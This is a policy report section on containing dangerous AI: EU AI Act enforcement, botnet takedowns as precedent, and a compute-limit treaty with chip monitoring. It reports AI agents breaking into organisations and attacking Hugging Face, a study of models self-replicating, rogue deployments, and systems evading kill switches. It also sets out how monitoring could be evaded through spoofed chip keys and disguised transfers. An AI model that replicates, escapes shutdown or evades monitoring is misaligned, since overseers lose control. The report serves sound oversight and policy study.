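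The defence seems right for this law. The presumption will catch some large, harmless models and miss some small, dangerous ones, but a developer can contest it, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds or change the threshold. A mistake mostly means extra paperwork and testing for somebody. Proposals to ban training above a certain amount of compute need a more accurate threshold, because a mistake there would stop a project.

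### From a request to a withdrawal

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers over general-purpose models. The Act's drafters designed these powers to escalate.

1. Request information. The AI Office can require technical documents, test results and other evidence that the developer is meeting its duties.
2. Evaluate the model. It can do this if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting a board of member states, as RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* sets out. The developer must provide access to the model, and to its source code if asked. A panel of 60 independent experts, mentioned in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can raise an alert that leads to an evaluation, and its members can help carry one out.
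3. Request measures. Under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that ignores a request for any of these steps risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. The developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

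Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk, but doesn't expressly require one before a withdrawal. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore try to go straight to withdrawal, the most drastic measure. EU market surveillance law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond first, except in urgent cases. A European withdrawal could in principle be nearly as fast as the June order against Fable 5, but only if the Commission were prepared to defend the urgency in court.

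The July amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office can order the company to keep its data, enter its business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. If somebody obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help and can call the police. Some countries require a judge's permission. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys. For the same $50 billion company, that is about $6.8 million a day, roughly a third of the maximum emergency penalty in the AI Kill Switch Act. Market surveillance law also lets authorities require internet companies to block access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk.

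### How quickly a developer must report

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, which start when the developer learns that its model was, or probably was, involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
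| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code is stricter than the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow 15 days for any incident. But like that bill, it depends on the company noticing the incident, which took 72 days in the Philadelphia case.

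### An attack on a Portuguese water company

Suppose somebody in Brazil sets up an agent to attack a water company in Portugal, and the agent permanently damages the pumps that supply a whole district. The agent runs on a model hosted in the United States. The model's developer also sells it in Europe and has signed the code. The developer learns of the model's role on Monday 1 March 2027.

Under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, the water company must separately warn the Portuguese authorities within 24 hours of discovering the attack. The developer must report to the AI Office, and where appropriate to the Portuguese authorities, by Wednesday 3 March. If it sends its first report on that day, its next update is due by 31 March. If somebody dies because the water supply fails, the developer must report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

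Anyone outside the developer may find it hard to start this process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the Commission's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model developers. Businesses that build products on the model have a separate channel, and the developer's staff can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. The water company fits neither description, so it would have to rely on the Portuguese authorities to pass on its evidence.

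Once it knew, the AI Office could demand the developer's records, test the model and have it withdrawn in all 27 member states. Being based in the US wouldn't protect the developer from a fine, because the Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU and requires them to appoint a representative there.

But a withdrawal would not stop the attack, because it ends the supply of the model to the European market and the attacker is in Brazil. European hospitals and businesses would lose access while the agent continued to work. Closing the attacker's account would be much more useful, and the developer would probably do it without being asked. If the developer refused, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model before it could demand a specific measure against a systemic risk, and the evaluation could take longer than the attack.

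Changes to the model itself could protect people beyond the EU, but Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether they will. Some argue that a developer can give European customers extra documents without changing the model it offers elsewhere. Others argue that European requirements will spread, because the code's safety measures apply to the model and maintaining a separate version for each market costs too much. The second view is more plausible for safeguards trained into the weights than for filters, which a developer can switch on only in some countries.

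European inspectors couldn't enter the American data centre, and would need US help to seize anything there. If the attacker had instead downloaded an open-weight model, the Commission could ask the developer to stop distributing it, but the copy in Brazil would keep running. Under the Act, recalling an AI system means having it returned, taken out of service or disabled, and a developer can't do any of these to a copy on someone else's machine. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

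### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

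According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the July amendments, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. The rules for models contain no such exception, so a developer that ignored the request would have taken a considerable risk.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer. The request to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests, because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

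Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it has a gap for unreleased models, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's best argument about the Hugging Face incident is probably that customers could already use one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had a continuing duty to manage that model's risks. That argument would not cover the research model behind most of the attack.

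These requests appear to be the only use of the new powers over models so far. No evaluation, fine or withdrawal has become public. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models are not yet fully subject to enforcement.

The AI Office is also short of people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Fortune (2026) wrote that month that the EU was expanding the office. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even METR's narrow investigation at OpenAI occupied three researchers for six days on site. A unit of 36 could manage a few such investigations at once, but would struggle to check every large developer's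 routine paperwork at the same time.

Politics may limit the AI Office more than staffing does. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Soares also reports that President Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law. According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and would focus on how people deploy AI.

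Leicht's doubts are reasonable, but the EU is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Requests for information are also a sensible start, because the AI Office needs evidence before it can justify anything stronger. A withdrawal would be a much harder test. Anthropic obeyed an order from its own government in June, but nobody yet knows whether an American developer would obey a European order if Washington told it not to.

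## Botnet takedowns: stopping software that runs on other people's machines

When Trent Teyema of the FBI asked how to stop malicious code that had got loose, police already had some practice from taking down botnets. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software (malware) and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Botnets are the closest thing police have handled to an AI system with many copies and no cooperative operator.

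### How a takedown works

Infected computers regularly contact servers that the criminals run to get instructions. Investigators look for these command servers, often by studying a captured copy of the malware, and police in each country that hosts one then get a court's permission to seize it. Switching the servers off leaves the infected computers without instructions, but the criminals may have spares. Police therefore often take over a server's internet address as well, so that the infected computers contact the police instead. This cuts the criminals off and shows investigators where the victims are.

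The malware is still on the victims' machines. Police can sometimes remove it by sending a command through the criminals' channel. This alters software on thousands of private computers without the owners' consent, so in the United States the FBI needs a warrant.

A US federal judge's search warrants normally cover only one of the country's 94 judicial districts, which is impractical for a botnet because the infected machines are usually spread across many. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches in other districts if someone has used technology to hide where a computer is, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. Agents normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant and must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, although a judge can let them delay the notice. The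 rule doesn't give an American judge power over computers abroad.

### Emotet, 2021: a police file in place of an update

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing banking details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers they had infected, and some of those customers installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2017, Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

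In January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of Emotet's infrastructure. It consisted of several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The operation took two years to plan, ZDNet's *Emotet* reports. Ukrainian police raided suspected operators on 26 January and arrested several of them, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Prolific Botnet Is Disrupted by Six-Nation Enforcement Team*.

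Police replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Emotet already downloaded updates automatically, so infected computers fetched the police file without police having to break into each one. The file stopped the criminals from communicating with those computers. The servers' records also contained the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The FBI warned more than 20 American hosting companies and authorities in more than 50 countries about hijacked servers.

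The police file didn't remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, so a company with ransomware on its network still had it afterwards. Schaffer cautioned in a newsletter at the time that many cybercriminals live in countries that won't help arrest them, such as Russia, and that hackers can recover quickly. Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after a takedown that had taken two years to plan. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that were already infected.

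### PlugX, 2023 to 2025: deletion under a warrant

The PlugX operation went further and deleted the malware. Mustang Panda, a group the US government says China paid, had used PlugX to steal information from governments, businesses and Chinese dissidents. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled one version of PlugX, and by July 2024 French police had taken over the infrastructure, according to Courthouse News.

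This version of PlugX contained a command that made it delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it worked, did not affect the computer's normal functions and did not collect the owner's content. A court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI probably needed nine because of the 14-day limit, as nine 14-day periods cover about four months.

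The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. It told the public only in January, as The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* reports, and asked internet providers to notify the owners. The operation needed separate legal arrangements in other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that disinfecting machines in ten countries involved sending 59,475 deletion files to 5,539 internet addresses.

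The hackers remained at large, and the FBI warned that computers could be infected again. PlugX also spread on USB sticks, which a command sent over the internet can't clean while they're unplugged. Even so, the PlugX cleanup is the best precedent for removing unwanted software from other people's machines on a large scale. The American operation ended about 16 months after the discovery of the server, and the malware didn't react to being removed.

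### Could an AI system spread in the same way?

The evidence on AI self-replication changed during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in tests, several models could copy a working AI system from one machine to another without human help.

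The two findings are compatible. The targets in the May tests were deliberately easy to break into and had none of the usual defences, and the models didn't have to rent anything. The experiment also didn't measure whether models would try to replicate on their own. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute said it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. But a person could tell a model to spread, just as people deliberately release ordinary malware, and some of the models that succeeded have public weights.

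Companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies. OpenAI has no threshold for it, and in 2026 Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger a stricter level of safeguards. If a self-replicating system escaped, authorities could use parts of the botnet takedown method but would have to replace others.

#### There may be no command server

Police cut infected computers off from Emotet by taking over the servers that sent them commands. An AI system that carries its own weights can operate without outside instructions, so there may be no server that police could seize to stop it. They would have to find and disable every copy separately. Taking over servers would still work against agents that rely on a hosted model. It might also disrupt copies that coordinate through a shared server, as OpenAI's agents did in July, although each copy could continue alone.

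A built-in delete command is also unlikely. PlugX had one because its creators wrote it, and Emotet accepted the police file because it came from Emotet's own update servers. A developer could try to build something similar into an agent, but anyone who wanted the agent to spread could remove it from an open-weight version. Police would then have to get into each machine through its owner, its hosting company or a security flaw.

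Investigators would also have to recognise the copy. Malware has no legitimate use on a victim's computer, but thousands of businesses may be running the same open-weight model for ordinary work, and a search for the weights alone would flag all of them. Investigators would need to find the program that runs the agent, its instructions or its network traffic. They would also have to test any automatic removal tool very carefully before using it on a hospital's server.

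#### It needs large chips

Self-copying AI models need scarcer hardware than botnets do, which helps the authorities. Emotet could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas the models that copied themselves in the May tests ran on one or two data-centre chips. Only a small fraction of servers reachable over the internet have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spreading outside the laboratory is probably finding such a server with a weakness the model can exploit.

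The files are also large. One of the tested models took up about 119 gigabytes, and the weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Cloud companies and network operators could look for large transfers that nobody ordered, unexpected use of chips, and new programs serving a model. But all of these are normal in data centres that host AI. A cloud company can check them against what its customer has paid for, which an outside network operator usually can't do.

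This advantage is likely to shrink. Two of the smaller models in the May tests could already fit on high-end consumer hardware. Investigators have fewer places to search when the chips that can run a capable model are easier to trace.

#### It must pay for computing power or steal it

A system that rents computers needs an account and money. Air and colleagues put the rental price of the single chip used for the smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, so running a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. Cloud companies can refuse customers who fail an identity check, and banks can freeze accounts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that models struggled with identity checks in particular.

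Cryptocurrency weakens the financial controls because nobody can freeze a bitcoin wallet without its key, although an exchange can freeze funds that pass through it. The same survey warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents" with their own wallets. Such an agent still needs a company that will accept its money, so authorities can intervene more dependably through cloud providers than through the currency.

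A system that steals computing power avoids the bill and the identity check, but the victim may notice. A business that rents its chips by the hour will probably notice unexplained use at night, while the owner of a powerful gaming computer may not. In the United States, theft also makes a Rule 41 warrant easier to obtain, because the rule's botnet provision covers damaged computers. If the system had rented its machines under a false name, investigators might have to rely on the rule's other provision, for hidden locations, or simply order the cloud company to close the account.

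#### It may adapt

The FBI could use the same tested command for four months because PlugX didn't change in response. An AI system might change, and a removal tool could then stop working soon after police first used it. Criminals also adapt to takedowns, and Emotet regularly altered its own code to avoid antivirus programs, but the criminals took months to rebuild the botnet. Nobody has tested how quickly a capable AI system would recover from a takedown. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade a kill switch.

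Coordination between countries matters more when a system can adapt, because if police in one country remove the copies there first, the remaining copies may have time to change. The Emotet raids took place in the same week for much the same reason. That timing would be hard to repeat if a company or government didn't cooperate, and a single country with many unregistered chips could leave the system somewhere to recover.

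### How many copies would authorities have to remove each day?

If the number of running copies doubles every seven days, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/7), or about 1.104, each day. To hold the number steady, authorities must remove a share r of the copies each day such that (1 − r) × 1.104 = 1, so r ≈ 9.4%. If the number doubles every day, authorities must remove half of the copies daily.

Small differences in the removal rate have large effects. The table starts with 1,000 copies that would double weekly if nobody intervened.

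| Share removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | about 19,500 |
| 5% | about 4,200 |
| 9.4% | about 1,000 |
| 20% | about 24 |

At 20% a day, getting down to the last copy would take roughly eight weeks. The FBI's PlugX operation averaged about 34 computers a day. If its 4,258 targets had been copies of an AI system that doubled weekly, the FBI would have had to remove about 400 on the first day just to prevent growth. The FBI wasn't working against such a deadline, so the average doesn't show how fast it could work. But it suggests that a series of two-week warrants and careful international preparation would be too slow without a lot of advance work.

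Preventing new copies helps as much as removing old ones. If cloud companies blocked half of all attempts to start new copies, the 1,000 copies would produce about 52 more on the first day instead of 104, and the removal rate needed to hold the number steady would fall to about 5%. A cloud company can probably block a suspicious new account more easily than police can clean a machine in another country.

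Slow detection gives the software more time to spread. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. In that time, one copy would become almost three if the number doubled weekly, or about a thousand if it doubled daily. Each copy in the May tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so the supply of vulnerable or rentable machines would probably limit growth more than the copying time.

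The calculation optimistically assumes that authorities can remove the same share of copies every day. They would probably first find the copies on well-run servers with proper records, then slow down as the remaining ones became harder to find. A single copy that survives on a disconnected disk could later start the process again.

Barnett notes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm. Society has lived with ordinary botnets for years. Keeping the number of copies low might be good enough for a weak system, much as police accept that they will never eliminate fraud, but even a few surviving copies might be too many if the system could attack power grids or help make a biological weapon.

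### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

A self-replicating system is easiest to stop inside the company that developed it, before it reaches anyone else's machines. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, assessed whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusions, which apply to February and March 2026.

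The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or made one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

The conclusion about shutdown is reassuring only if the company is already looking for a problem. In July, OpenAI didn't realise for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It stopped the models once it made the shutdown a priority, which is consistent with METR's assessment, but the delay shows how much can happen before a high-priority effort begins.

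METR's conclusion applies only to machines inside the four companies. A developer can switch off its own data centre without a warrant or a foreign government's permission, but police would often need both to deal with a copy running on other people's computers. The assessment also covers agents from February and March 2026, and by METR's own forecast it is probably less reassuring now than it was in May.

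### From isolating machines to cutting the power

If police and cloud companies could not keep up, governments would have to consider measures that hurt everyone else too. Gruetzemacher proposes escalating in stages against an AI system that actively resists control. Governments would first monitor more closely and isolate particular machines. They would then shut down parts of a network and deny the system computing power, with international help. They would cut off electric power or industrial production only in the most extreme cases, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

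Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for cases where control fails by accident, such as when many trading agents interact too fast for people to follow. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically after a sharp fall, and a similar mechanism could stop the agents until people understand the problem. Companies and regulators could install these circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. They would be less dependable against a system that deliberately worked around them.

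In both cases, authorities still have work to do after containment. Gruetzemacher wants them to eliminate the threat before they relax the restrictions, because dormant copies could start up again. Emotet's return is a mild example of the problem, since the takedown broke up the network but left some of the means to rebuild it.

### RAND's last resorts

In a November 2025 RAND analysis, Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against an AI system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent threat to human survival or to the government. The analysis left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. The three global options are therefore for situations in which authorities can no longer do so.

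#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The effect is strongest over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The pulse might fail to disable the most important machines. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so people would probably lose the electricity and communications they need to fight the AI system, while some of its computers survived. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option at all, which seems right.

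#### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI system to spread and coordinate. One way is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States, so the US government might be able to act quickly. But other computers store copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Even after that, software that already had the numerical addresses could still connect.

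Another way is to stop the largest network operators from telling one another where to send traffic. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at the same time. Physically disconnecting equipment would be more reliable but far more work, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points, along with key groups of cables, would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some.

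Banking, emergency services, factories and traffic control all rely on the internet, so shutting it down would cause enormous economic damage and kill people. It would also leave every existing copy of the AI system in place. Police would have to find those copies without the internet, and could no longer use the kind of remote command that removed PlugX. A brief shutdown might still make sense to stop the system spreading further, provided that governments had already agreed how to communicate and what to do next.

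#### Specialised counter-software

The third option is to use other software against the rogue system. Vermeer describes one type, "digital vermin", that would copy itself onto vulnerable machines and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another type, a hunter-killer program, would find and delete the rogue system's copies. Unlike the rogue system, it could run on entire data centres provided by governments or companies, which might be a decisive advantage.

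Nobody has shown that either type would work, and both would have to break into other people's computers. The vermin would also be the kind of self-replicating system that the Beijing scientists wanted to prohibit, and if it escaped control, authorities would have two systems to stop. An off switch would reduce that risk, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it. Similarly, the restrictions that keep a hunter-killer program under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue system. Vermeer still considers specialised AI tools more likely to work than the other two options. They would at least do less damage to everyone else, and governments could start by testing versions that cannot copy themselves.

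#### Preparing before an emergency

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, such as by sending out counter-software first and then restricting the internet to limit further spread. Even together, they might not be enough. Vermeer thinks it is more useful to arrange local and regional responses with other countries and companies beforehand, so that a government doesn't have to choose between acting alone and doing nothing. The botnet cases support this. French police, a private company and the FBI could remove PlugX together because they had agreed on a method, tested it and obtained legal permission before they started.

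Preparation would also have to cover the damage the response itself causes. Gruetzemacher proposes investing in food supplies, medicine and backup electricity, partly because leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown in time if they know people can survive it.

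## A limit on training and monitored data centres: keeping intervention possible

Botnet takedowns begin after the software has spread. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, want governments to intervene much earlier, before a company trains a model that nobody could stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above a compute threshold, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, restrict some research and check that every member complied.

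The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters believe that developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. One of them, Barnett, made the more modest argument in August 2026 that governments should keep the ability to restrain AI even if they don't want to use it yet.

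### The four limits

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They therefore propose limiting computing power, and they measure hardware in units of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip.

| Limit | Effect | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on larger training runs | Slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025 |
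| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger runs that modify an existing model | Nobody can recall published weights, but governments can stop major upgrades to them |
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval | Takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident |
| 16 H100s or equivalent | Larger clusters must be in monitored data centres | Would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

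The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Crossing it would be illegal, whereas crossing the EU's threshold only brings extra duties. By 2025, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, had already been trained with about three times as much computation as the limit allows. The limit was set low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because algorithms were expected to improve before any treaty took effect.

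A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give its code and data to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Its head could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

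### Why the limit applies before training

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a few chips can run the finished model. Inspectors can find a building that holds 100,000 chips. Once the weights exist, inspectors would have to watch every machine that could run the model, including many that the treaty leaves unmonitored. A cluster of sixteen H100s is small enough to escape monitoring and has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The weights of today's top open models take up around a terabyte, so such a cluster could probably run one of them, or a dangerous model of the same size.

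Deleting the model afterwards would not be enough, because nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. A government could delete every copy and still fail to convince a rival that it had. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model.

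The treaty would let people keep running existing models, based on a 2025 judgement that they were not yet dangerous enough to need monitoring. That judgement is harder to defend now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model also covers one that can substantially help to build a dangerous successor. A government that adopted the treaty next year might therefore have to monitor inference from the first day. Monitoring would be manageable for Astra as long as its weights stay with OpenAI, but not for a similar model that anyone can download.

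### How governments could lose the ability to intervene

Barnett describes 15 developments that would make restraint harder, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones | – |
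| Training limit | – | Training spreads across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need much less training |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that runs and spreads by itself |
| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of punishment aren't credible | Society depends on AI; power shifts between states, or they go to war | – |

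All five developments in the last column involve knowledge or files, which people can copy but can't reliably take back. Most of the political obstacles could disappear if leaders changed their minds. Lost chips fall in between, partly because AI chips typically last only a few years. If governments tracked all new production, an old secret stockpile would gradually matter less.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the developments make one another worse. For example, untracked chips are more dangerous if better algorithms let their owner do more with them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. 1,000 of these chips working together could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days.

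### How quickly better algorithms would erode the limit

If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a training run that needs N times the limit today will fit under it after ln N ÷ ln g years. For example, if a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, 100 times the limit, its training would fit under the limit after ln 100 ÷ ln g years.

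| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until the run is legal with approval | Time until it needs no approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

By the end of the last column's period, 16 H100s could train the model in a week without anyone having to know.

The correct rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and Scher and colleagues use the lowest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less training. The median was about 10, but there were few models to compare, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the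 computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

Erosion might be slower under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured efficiency gains may come from larger training budgets rather than a steady stream of new ideas. If so, keeping budgets small would also slow efficiency gains. AI systems that do research could speed up these gains using only inference, which the treaty would still permit.

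The coalition could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but it would then have to monitor smaller clusters and eventually, perhaps, home computers. Scher and colleagues don't want that, so they would restrict research instead. Members would ban or supervise the design of more efficient AI chips and any work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. The treaty's lifespan depends heavily on these restrictions. The 100-fold margin would last about 25 years if they held algorithmic improvement to 1.2 times a year, but just over four years if algorithms improved three times a year.

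Developers could also cheat by combining small clusters. One group of 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 24 groups working together perfectly would take only a month. This would be illegal, because the treaty counts chips as one cluster if they have fast connections or work together, but inspectors might not notice. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might be able to disguise them.

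### Finding the chips

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the technology for each part of such a plan. They gave a high grade if there was no technological hurdle, a medium grade if real-world use needed significant work, and a low grade if nobody had a working prototype or important details were still undefined. Tracking shipments and inspecting data centres got high grades, while moving chips into registered data centres got a medium grade.

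Large sites are easy to find. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them uses as much electricity as a city and needs power lines visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody has turned one into a secret data centre. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

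Under the proposed timetable, governments would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10 and those of more than 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take until the second year, although the treaty's text requires members to register every cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days. Owners would have to move small clusters into a monitored building, but they would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

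New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print them. If inspectors tracked each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, they would have far fewer to search for later.

Chips could also help authorities check where they are located. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method, in which a server at a known location sends a chip a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The delay before the reply shows the chip's maximum distance from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International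 Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from elsewhere.

Barnett and colleagues gave location checks built into the hardware a low grade. Companies and lawmakers have made some progress since. Nvidia has developed a location check that data centres can choose to install, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Smugglers would choose not to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks mandatory for advanced chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting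 tougher China AI chip curbs*.

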